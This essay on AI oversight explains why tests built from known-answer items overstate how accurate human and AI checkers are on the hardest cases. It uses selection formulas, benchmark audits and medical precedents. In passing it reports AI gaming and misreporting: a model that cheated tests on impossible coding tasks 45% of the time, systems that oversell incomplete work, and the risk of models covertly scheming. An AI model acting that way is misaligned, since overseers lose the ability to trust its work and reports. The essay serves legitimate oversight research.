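# Why known-answer test items overstate overseer accuracy on the hardest cases

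## What a known-answer test measures

People and AI models now check much of the work that other AI systems produce. To measure how often such a checker is right, evaluators usually give it test cases whose correct verdict someone has already established. For example, a reviewer of mathematical proofs might judge 500 solutions to solved problems and get 480 right, a score of 96%. If the same reviewer then receives proposed solutions to problems that nobody has solved, the only accuracy figure available is still the 96%, which was measured on a different kind of problem.

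Mathematicians faced that second task in October 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts of the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Those withdrawals reflect only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't establish an error rate for the manuscripts or for the people reading them.

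### The terms, on one set of counts

An *overseer* is the person, model or combination of the two that judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. The word comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker party can supervise a stronger AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

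A *known-answer item* is a test case for which someone established the correct verdict independently of the overseer under test. The verdicts that count as correct in scoring make up the *answer key*. A *frontier item* is a case from real use, at the limit of what the overseer can judge, which has no established answer at the time of judging. Here is one way the reviewer could have scored 96%:

| | Solution is correct | Solution is wrong | Total |
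|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 392 | 12 | 404 |
| Reviewer rejects | 8 | 88 | 96 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct solutions that the reviewer fails, here 8 of 400, or 2%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that the reviewer passes, here 12 of 100, or 12%. The *base rate* is the share of all solutions that are correct, here 80%. *Precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 392 of 404, or about 97%. Some papers use other names. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for instance, uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers accepted and "false-positive rate" for the false acceptance rate.

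The two error rates can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers, cites a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of mathematics problems and wrongly accepted none. A single accuracy figure combines the two rates, weighted by the mix of correct and incorrect answers that the test's designer chose. On the set above, a reviewer who accepted everything unread would score 80%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) warns that unbalanced test sets inflate accuracy in this way, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the false acceptance rate separately, because overall accuracy can hide a high one.

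Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the overseer. Write *t* for the share of correct solutions accepted, *f* for the false acceptance rate and *p* for the base rate. Then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Iyengar (2026) uses this quantity in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* to study systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a checker accepts. On any one task, more attempts cannot raise the chance of submitting a correct answer above this quantity.

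Suppose that only 20% of the solutions to unsolved problems are correct, and that the reviewer's two error rates stay the same. Out of 500 solutions, the reviewer accepts 98 correct ones and 48 wrong ones, so precision falls to 67% and accuracy to 90%. If the false acceptance rate also rises to 40%, the reviewer accepts 160 wrong solutions and precision drops to 38%. A test score can therefore mislead about real use because the mix of correct and wrong submissions has changed, or because the overseer's error rates have. Correcting for the mix takes only a decent estimate of the new base rate. Correcting for the error rates requires knowing how the overseer behaves on the new items, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

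### Why overseers need tests at all

An overseer finds out that it accepted a wrong answer only if something later breaks. The submitter has no reason to complain, and the wrong answer is grouped with the right ones that the overseer accepted.

Inspecting the overseer does not help much either. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on automatic verifiers for AI agents' work, argues that neither a verifier's source code nor its leaderboard score shows whether it rejects wrong solutions and accepts correct ones; testing this requires candidate solutions whose correctness is known independently. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) faced the same limit in studying how a biasing cue shifts AI judges' verdicts. Where a deterministic check of success existed, the study could identify a changed verdict as an error. Without one, it could measure how far the cue shifted the verdicts, but could not call every shift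 a mistake with the same certainty.

Auditing a checker's decisions after the fact fills in only part of the table. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes a system that searches for research problems that have since been solved. Nobody has a labelled list of such problems, so the evaluation examined the system's own outputs. This measures precision but not how many genuine solutions the system missed. In the reviewer's table, the equivalent is checking only the "accepts" row. The false acceptance rate is calculated from the "wrong" column, so it also requires checking the solutions the reviewer rejected.

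### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

Some kinds of work are much harder to test with known answers than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone can specify what makes it one. The difficulty arises with what the paper calls *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

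If reviewers erred at random, a panel's majority vote could correct individual mistakes and produce a usable answer key. But when reviewers share a systematic bias, the panel converges on the same wrong verdict, and an overseer who makes the same mistake would be scored as correct.

Bowkis and colleagues are worried about one such task in particular, the overall safety assessment: an estimate of the probability that a new AI model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely put the model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as honesty evaluations, and then judge how much the proxies reveal about the model. No key exists for that last judgement. If an overseer or a research agent has learned on easier tasks, there is no direct way to measure whether the skill carried over, because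 measuring it would require scoring performance on the very task that nobody can score. (The paper proposes substitute tasks with known answers for research purposes.)

The paper also argues that the errors left after training will be unusually hard to spot, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. It infers this from how training works and does not measure it, and it acknowledges that many errors in current AI research output are still fairly easy to catch. It does cite signs that behaviour worsens as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 by default tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a similar pattern from one researcher's experience, in which AI systems oversell sloppy or incomplete work mostly on larger, harder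 tasks.

A crisp task is not necessarily testable, though. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but by late November 2026 only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, somebody has to read the argument. Even when a formal proof exists, it may not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a Cambridge-led study which found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid motion, did not correspond to the written paper. The lead researcher thought the code probably did reflect a valid solution, but a reader who assumed it verified the paper would still have been wrong.

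What decides whether an item can enter a test is therefore its *checkability*: whether someone can establish the correct verdict at an acceptable cost.

### The argument in three premises

The case that known-answer tests overstate an overseer's accuracy on frontier items goes like this:

1. An item can have a known answer only if someone was able to check it.
2. Checkable items are, on the whole, easier for the overseer than frontier items.
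3. People read the test result as applying to frontier items.

The premises are different sorts of claim, and they need different evidence.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. The useful evidence is about how people make answer keys and how much work that takes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) built one of its test sets from 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. For the invalid half, AI models wrote solutions, another model graded them against the official ones, and human experts confirmed the failures. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems step by step. This took more than 500 hours of labour even with official solutions to work from, and grading without them takes more.

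Premise 1 needs two qualifications. First, an answer can be checkable before anyone knows it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a benchmark of real-world research problems, requires only that a correct solution be recognisable when it appears. Some hard problems have answers that are easy to confirm, so a test can include problems well beyond what anyone has solved. Second, the answer key can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites audits that found faulty references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a popular coding test, and for about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of graded mathematical steps. Where the key is wrong, an overseer loses marks for judging correctly and gains them for making the same mistake.

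The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is an empirical claim. Testing it requires the same overseer's results on items of different difficulty, which Pandit and colleagues provide. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built to grade mathematical reasoning, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in a solution on an older benchmark and 37.3 on theirs. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, so an overseer that does well on only one of them scores low.) Weaker verifiers did badly because they marked nearly every step as correct, which greatly increased their false acceptances. GPT-5 averaged about 90% across correct and flawed solutions when it judged whole answers, so these items were not at its frontier.

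The older benchmark's problems differed in difficulty from the new one's, and weaker models had written its solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to several thousand questions and sorted the questions by how often models solved them. On harder questions, the verifiers rejected more correct answers. Their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear link to difficulty, but it fell substantially as the model that wrote the answer got stronger. Premise 2 in its plain form thus holds for false rejections and is doubtful for false acceptances, at least over the range of questions they could score. But frontier items tend to come from the strongest models available, so false acceptances may well rise there anyway, though question difficulty would have little to do with it.

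Other results are mixed. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on recordings of agents operating phones, browsers and desktop computers, and found false acceptances concentrated on long runs and in domains that are hard to verify. The human-written checks behind that comparison are imperfect. Iyengar, by contrast, mentions AI checkers of software patches that are more lenient on easy issues. For such a checker, a test made of easy items would overstate the false acceptance rate.

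Difficulty also has to be judged for the particular overseer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models of similar overall quality and found that the items they got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In Iyengar's data on mathematics, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Some items seem to be hard for nearly every judge and others only for a particular one, so a difficulty rating taken from one overseer may transfer poorly to another. All of these studies needed an answer key, so they compare easier checkable items with harder checkable ones, and extending their results to uncheckable items is an inference.

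Premise 3 is about how people use the score. The evidence for it is published claims and deployment decisions that quote a test result for work the test did not cover. Sometimes this step is explicit. For example, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that it compares ways of validating answers to unsolved questions by trying them on a surrogate exam with known answers. Someone who quotes the reviewer's 96% only for solutions to solved problems does not overstate the reviewer's accuracy, so the argument does not apply to them.

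### Average accuracy and hardest-case accuracy

People who say that known-answer tests overstate an overseer's accuracy often conflate two claims. The first is that the test score exceeds the overseer's average accuracy over everything it judges in use. The second is that the score exceeds its accuracy on the hardest cases, which can be true even when the first claim is false.

Suppose 90% of the reviewer's real caseload is routine and 10% is frontier items, and the reviewer is right on 98% of the routine cases and 78% of the frontier ones. Average accuracy in use is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 78% = 96%, exactly the test score. But that score is 18 percentage points too high for frontier items, where the reviewer's error rate is 22% rather than the 4% the score implies.

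A harder test can understate average accuracy in use while still overstating accuracy on frontier items. Suppose the examiner fills the test with olympiad problems and the reviewer scores 90%. That score is 6 points below the reviewer's average accuracy in use and 12 points above the reviewer's accuracy on frontier items. Test designers can answer the claim that a test overstates average accuracy by showing that its items are harder than everyday work, but this doesn't show that the items are as hard as the frontier ones.

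Averages also hide this kind of variation in real data. Iyengar measured how often a verifier scoring attempted fixes to real software issues ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one. The rate was 0.79 when attempts from all the issues were pooled, but 0.75 when only attempts at the same issue were compared. Part of the verifier's apparent skill came from giving higher scores to attempts at easier issues, which doesn't help someone choose between two candidate fixes for one difficult issue.

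Whether an organisation needs to know its reviewers' average accuracy or their accuracy on the hardest cases depends on which mistakes cause its losses. A company whose reviewers pass thousands of small, easily reversed code changes a day can reasonably plan around the average. For a single judgement that a new model is safe to deploy, average accuracy on easier judgements is nearly irrelevant.

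## How selection for known answers makes test items easier

A test built from known-answer items leaves out every case that nobody could check. The score exceeds the overseer's real accuracy by an amount that depends on how common those cases are and how much worse the overseer does on them than on the test items.

### The selection formula

Take a case at random from everything the overseer judges. Let E be the event that the overseer's verdict is wrong, and let C equal 1 if the case is checkable and 0 if it isn't. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two groups:

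P(E) = P(C=1) · P(E|C=1) + P(C=0) · P(E|C=0)

A test that draws fairly from the checkable cases measures only P(E|C=1). Subtracting that from both sides gives the amount by which the test understates the error rate:

P(E) − P(E|C=1) = P(C=0) · [P(E|C=0) − P(E|C=1)]

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 cases, of which 700 are checkable, and errs on 4% of the checkable cases and 30% of the rest. That makes 28 errors in the first group and 90 in the second, for a true error rate of 11.8%. The test can include only checkable cases, so it measures an error rate of 4%. That is 7.8 percentage points too low overall and 26 points too low for the uncheckable cases, which account for about three quarters of the overseer's mistakes.

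The same gap equals −Cov(E,C)/P(C=1), where the covariance Cov(E,C) measures whether errors and checkability tend to occur together. Here the covariance is 0.028 − 0.118 × 0.7 = −0.0546, and reversing its sign and dividing by 0.7 gives the 7.8 points. The test understates the error rate only if errors are rarer where checking is possible. If some cases are uncheckable only because the records are confidential, the covariance may be zero, and then the test is right on average however few cases anyone can check. If the overseer does better on the uncheckable cases, the test overstates the error rate.

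The formula also gives the bias in the false acceptance rate when restricted to wrong outputs, and the bias in the false rejection rate when restricted to correct outputs. The two biases can differ. If difficulty mainly affects false rejections, as in the results of Zhou and colleagues, selecting easy questions could distort the false rejection rate and leave the false acceptance rate unchanged.

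The formula requires every uncheckable case to have a correct verdict, even if nobody can establish it, which may not be true of the fuzziest tasks. The formula is also an identity, so it provides no evidence about the size of the bias. The 30% above is an assumption; without it, the true error rate in the example could be anything from 2.8% to 32.8%.

### Four filters on the way into a test

A test item's author has to know the answer, but the item can still be very hard. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Most people could not solve these problems, but the set won't include one that would take its author ten years. Authors can start from a result they know and build a question around it, so a question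 can be much harder to answer than it was to write. Similarly, someone who plants an error in sound work knows the verdict without having to work it out. An overseer facing a frontier item has no known answer to start from, and neither does anyone who might check the overseer.

Experts then have to agree on the answer, a filter that the science test GPQA Diamond, described below, applies explicitly.

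A program usually also has to be able to score the item. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists "easy to grade" as part of the traditional recipe for an AI test, along with text-only questions, short tasks and experts who outperform the models. Dropping any of these takes more time and money. FrontierMath requires a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often an integer. Nobody can submit a proof that way, so a test built from these answers doesn't measure whether an overseer can find the one bad step in a twenty-page argument.

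This filter can remove many questions before any person sees them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) needed questions on which people could grade free-form answers. It had a model rate the suitability of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 1 to 10, and kept the 5,500 that scored at least 8. People then graded answers to a sample of 800. A question can be unsuitable because it is vague rather than hard, so this step may have changed the difficulty very little. But the graders' accuracy on the other 6,500 questions is unknown.

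Finally, test designers drop disputed items. SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks from real software projects, each pairing a reported issue with hidden tests that check proposed fixes. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, and some issue descriptions had several reasonable readings. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500. Dropping unclear tasks makes sense for a test of coding ability, since it's unfair to fail a model for guessing wrong about an ambiguous request. But a code reviewer often gets ambiguous requests and has to decide whether the change does what the requester wanted. A cleaned test contains fewer cases where that decision is difficult.

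### Expert agreement in GPQA Diamond

Experts wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did on them. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

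The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions. For each one, both experts who tried it had to answer correctly, and most of the non-experts had to answer incorrectly.

If the builders applied the first condition strictly, the original experts' accuracy on Diamond is 100% by construction, so that figure reflects the selection rule rather than their ability. The condition should also raise the scores of experts who had no part in the screening. Suppose each expert has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easier questions and a 50% chance on each of 500 harder ones, for an average of 70%. If the test keeps only the questions that two experts both answer correctly, working independently, it will have about 405 easier questions and 125 harder ones. A third expert would be expected to score about 81% on those 530 questions, which is 11 points above their accuracy on the original 1,000, even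 though every answer in the key is correct.

Experts recruited later scored well below 100%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's o1 model outscored people with PhDs it had hired to answer the Diamond questions. Since o1 scored 77.3% on single attempts and 78.0% by majority vote over 64 attempts, the new experts must have missed more than a fifth of the questions. *GPQA*, a documentation page on a UK government site, lists a human expert baseline of 69.7% for Diamond but doesn't make clear which experts achieved it.

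These later scores aren't clearly higher than the 65% to 74% on the full set, which my toy example might lead one to expect.

This is probably because the second condition removed questions that non-experts could answer, which made the test harder again. OpenAI's recruits may also have differed from the original experts in skill or motivation. GPQA Diamond is therefore good evidence that the people who screen a test can't use their own scores on it, but weak evidence that selecting for agreement made the test easier for everyone else. The discarded questions also include those the experts disagreed on, where an expert overseer is most likely to be wrong.

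### Where answer keys go wrong

Answer keys for hard items are often wrong, though the cases discussed so far had correct keys. The best evidence of these errors comes from audits of coding and mathematics tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required implementation details the task never mentioned. In one case they required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. All of these tasks had passed the earlier review by three engineers. But OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so we can't conclude from its figure that the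 hard tasks were flawed more often than the easy ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* by auditing SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training. Two AI models compared every requirement in the hidden tests with the issue description, without knowing how often anyone solved the task. When either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed on the suspect detail. The task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected this fix and the auditing models judged it reasonable.

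The researchers measured difficulty by having a small model attempt each task eight times. In their sample of original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from a separate project gave 61% and 21%, so the contrast doesn't rest entirely on AI judgement.

Keys that accept bad work were common at every level of difficulty, unlike keys that reject good work, which were concentrated on the hard tasks. Among the distinct patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, at least 26% were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at each level.

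Errors in FrontierMath were no more common among the hardest problems than among the easier ones. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%), and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%).

The two datasets probably disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. If a test rejects correct fixes, models will fail the task, and a researcher who goes by pass rates will classify it as hard. Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Once they added the missing requirement to a description, the small model solved the repaired tasks about two more times out of eight. One task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence. FrontierMath's tiers describe the level of the mathematics, so a wrong answer in the key doesn't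 by itself move a problem into a higher tier. The safest conclusion is that keys fail most often on items that models can't solve. It is much less clear whether they fail more often on items that are hard in themselves.

*Tampered ML* (2026), a test of judgement about machine-learning research, weakly supports the first conclusion. Human validators compared original study designs with tampered versions. They picked the original, which is scored as the better design, in 59% of 210 items, and in 51% of the 79 items that none of three baseline models had solved. Only one validator reviewed each item, and the paper cautions against reading these rates as human performance.

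FrontierMath also provides evidence of how well experts estimate the errors in an answer key. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10%, which it called conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second reviewers were overseers working on difficult items without an independent key, and they seem to have missed most of the errors. The counts may not be strictly comparable, because the later count could include faults that the earlier reviewers would have considered minor.

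### What a faulty key does to the score

Whether a faulty key raises or lowers an overseer's score depends on how many mistakes the two have in common.

Let *e* be the overseer's true error rate, *k* the share of verdicts in the key that are wrong, and *s* the share of items on which both are wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so the overseer and the key disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Therefore

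measured error = *e* + *k* − 2*s*.

Here is what happens on 1,000 items when the overseer is wrong on 200 and the key is wrong on 150:

| Mistakes in common | Disagreements with the key | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 35% |
| 30 (the mistakes are independent) | 290 | 29% |
| 75 (half of the key's mistakes) | 200 | 20% |
| 150 (all of the key's mistakes) | 50 | 5% |

The true error rate is 20% in every row. The score matches the overseer's true accuracy when the overseer repeats exactly half of the key's mistakes, whatever its own error rate. If it repeats more than half, the score overstates its accuracy.

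Overseers may share a key's mistakes, since the experts who write the key and the experts who take the test may have learned the same misconception. AI overseers may also have seen the key. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce reference fixes or specific details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never called for, and the model recalled it from memory in its reasoning. A model reviewing fixes with that memory might reject good ones that lacked the parameter, and the faulty key would count those rejections as correct.

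The same overlap determines whether removing the faulty items corrects the measured error. If the overseer's mistakes are independent of the key's, removing the 150 faulty items leaves 850, of which the overseer gets 170 wrong, so the measured error is the true 20%. If the overseer shares all of the key's mistakes, only 50 errors remain among the 850, and the measured error is 5.9%. This is far too low even though the key is now perfect, because the overseer got all 150 of the removed items wrong. In the selection formula, those 150 items are now the uncheckable group.

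Correcting the items would avoid this, but correction is harder than removal. Zhang and colleagues accepted only 184 of 588 attempted repairs. Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty FrontierMath problems, but it removed 14% of Tier 4 (seven problems), compared with under 2% of the easier tiers. With so few Tier 4 problems removed, the difference is suggestive at best.

Tasks that the small model never solved made up 54% of the pool from which the researchers drew their original sample, but only 13% of the collection they released after the SWE-Gym audit. Many of the missing tasks probably looked hard only because their tests were faulty, and some became solvable once repaired, so the drop doesn't measure how much real difficulty was lost. But scoring an overseer on the audited collection will reveal little about how it handles the missing tasks.

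### Two precedents from medicine

Medical researchers dealt with related problems decades ago. They evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a *gold standard*, a more reliable examination that is often expensive or invasive.

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein described *spectrum bias*, in which a diagnostic test's error rates can change with the mix of patients. A test will look more accurate in a study that compares people with advanced disease to people in excellent health than in a clinic full of mild and ambiguous cases. Testing an overseer on glaring errors and clean solutions would inflate the overseer's measured accuracy in the same way.

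*Verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983, arises when the result of the test under evaluation affects which patients also get the gold-standard test. Doctors are more likely to order the gold standard after a positive result.

The same can happen with an overseer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 200 solutions and accepts 800. The submitters appeal every rejection, and a full check finds that 160 of the rejected solutions were wrong and 40 were correct. Someone also checks a random 80 of the accepted solutions and finds 8 wrong ones. Among the checked solutions, the reviewer accepted 8 of 168 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 5%. But only a tenth of the accepted solutions were checked, so there are probably about 80 wrong ones among the 800, and the real rate is about 80 in 240, or 33%. The same correction lowers the false rejection rate from 36% to 5%.

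The two biases can occur separately. A study can enrol an unrepresentative group but give every participant the gold standard test, or it can enrol a representative group but give the test only to an unrepresentative subset. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the second problem. The engineers checked the answer key only for tasks where o3 struggled, a method that works well for finding tests that reject correct fixes but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones.

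Known-answer tests are usually closer to the first case, since designers choose the items before the overseer sees them. The medical remedies are also harder to apply to them. The reweighting above works because the 80 checked acceptances were a random sample of all 800. If the checker had skipped the solutions that were too difficult to check, multiplying by ten would give the wrong answer. A hospital can usually give the gold-standard test to a patient who missed it, at some cost and risk, but there may be no gold standard for a proof that no living mathematician can follow.

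### Tests that are harder than ordinary work

Many test sets are deliberately harder than everyday use, so one might object that selection makes test items harder, not easier. For one set of science questions, OpenAI worked with olympiad medallists and research scientists, and the process included some selection against the company's own models.

The objection is right about averages. In the earlier example, the overseer made 28 errors on 700 checkable cases. Suppose 15 of those errors fall on the 100 hardest, and the test designer uses only those 100. The measured error rate is then 15%, higher than the true average of 11.8%, so anyone using the test to plan around average performance would expect too many errors.

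Faulty answer keys can raise the reported error rate further. A designer who keeps the items that models fail will also collect items whose keys reject correct answers, as the SWE-Gym results suggest. An overseer who rightly accepts those answers will be marked wrong. Similarly, OpenAI said its SWE-Bench Pro audit pointed to "the difficulty of curating hard but fair benchmarks".

For the 300 uncheckable cases, though, the overseer's error rate in the example is 30%, so a test that gives 15% still understates it by half. A designer can make the test harder only by choosing among items that somebody can answer. This limit tightens as models overtake experts, because experts run out of questions that they can answer and models can't. Epoch AI considers GPQA saturated and the method behind it obsolete for roughly this reason.

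The formula allows a checkable test to be harder for a particular overseer than the frontier items are. A clever author might write such a test, for example by building questions backwards from obscure results. But to show that the test was hard enough, the author would need to know how often the overseer errs on the frontier items.

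## Planted errors and errors discovered later

To measure a false acceptance rate, a test designer needs outputs that are definitely wrong. Two common ways to get them are to insert a flaw into a correct output and to collect outputs in which somebody eventually noticed a flaw.

Whoever plants a flaw already knows about it, so a planted flaw can in principle be subtler than any a reviewer has caught. The original output doesn't have to be correct. If someone breaks a step in an unchecked proof, the altered proof is wrong whether or not the original was right, so researchers could use planted flaws to measure false acceptances (though not false rejections) on some frontier items. But the planter has to understand the step well enough to be sure that the change invalidates the proof, and people can only plant mistakes they can think of. An edit may also leave traces, such as a variable name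 that no longer fits.

Errors discovered later are real mistakes, so they avoid the problems with planted errors. But they are known because a reviewer, a reader or a crash exposed them, so a collection of them overrepresents mistakes that people can notice.

### How FindTheFlaws got its errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors. For 191 GPQA Diamond questions, a GPT-4 model drafted flawed solutions, and specialists, most with PhDs, revised the majority of these drafts. The specialists aimed for errors that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, usually because the expert couldn't build a convincing wrong argument for the original ones.

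For a coding set called Python650, GPT-4 inserted subtle bugs into correct programs. The team confirmed the bugs by running test cases, then kept 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 failed to detect.

The medical set, Adversarial MedQA, has no planted errors. A GPT-4 model answered exam questions, and the team chose questions so that 80% of its answers were wrong. The researchers left out of their results the 97 of 319 questions on which neither of two clinicians arrived at the official answer. In a set of surgical arguments, a sentence counted as flawed only if two reviewers independently objected to it. The scoring excluded the 479 sentences, a fifth of the total, to which only one objected. The natural errors in both sets therefore passed through the expert-agreement filter described earlier.

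Human programmers accepted about 2% of the flawed Python650 programs, while a clinician accepted about 56% of the flawed medical answers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of planting on how easily errors are caught, because a programmer can run the code, and the medical questions were ones that had already led a capable model to a wrong answer.

The AI results don't fit that conclusion either. In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues scored models on telling correct solutions from flawed ones, using F1, which combines precision with the share of correct solutions accepted. The best scores were 0.98 on Python650, 0.94 on the medical answers and 0.80 on the GPQA solutions. Accepting every solution would score 0.67 on the GPQA set. The mix of correct and flawed solutions varies between sets, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the flaws experts had worked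 on were apparently the hardest of the three to detect, and the best later model did well on bugs chosen because they fooled GPT-4. The difficulty of a planted flaw depends heavily on who plants it and which overseer they have in mind.

The researchers acknowledge that introducing flaws is partly artificial, and that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

### Fault seeding

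Software engineers met this problem decades ago with *fault seeding*, a method usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s. They add a known number of bugs to a program before testing, then use the share that testers find to estimate how many natural bugs the testers missed.

Suppose the engineers seed 100 bugs, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If the testers catch natural bugs at the same 80% rate, the program had 50 natural bugs and 10 remain. In general,

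estimated natural bugs = natural bugs found × (bugs seeded / seeded bugs found).

The calculation assumes that seeded and natural bugs are equally easy to find. If the testers catch only 40% of the natural ones, there were 100 natural bugs, and 60 remain rather than 10. The estimate can also be too high. If the seeded bugs are so obscure that the testers find only 20 of them, the estimate is 200 natural bugs when there were only 100.

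A false acceptance rate measured on planted errors relies on the same assumption. In the first example, the testers miss 20% of the planted bugs and 60% of the natural ones, and no one could detect this difference from the planted results alone.

### Inserted and noticed bugs in the CriticGPT study

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, compares planted and natural errors. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. The model is now several generations old, but few studies have compared the two kinds of error so directly.

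In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Planting bugs also made scoring easier, because the person who inserted a bug could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. The study also used natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had previously rated poorly while pointing out a clear problem.

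The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average. The paper's explanation is that someone had already caught the natural bugs. This result contradicts the claim that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, at least for natural errors that a reviewer had noticed.

The type of bug also affected which AI critic looked better. A basic version of CriticGPT missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did, but its reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on noticed bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, which made up most of its training data. They also suspect that it was more cautious about raising problems and that ChatGPT had benefited from more training. Someone who compared the two critics only on inserted bugs could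 therefore have chosen the one that was less thorough on noticed bugs.

Neither set included bugs that reviewers had missed, but another experiment gives some idea of how common missed errors were. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

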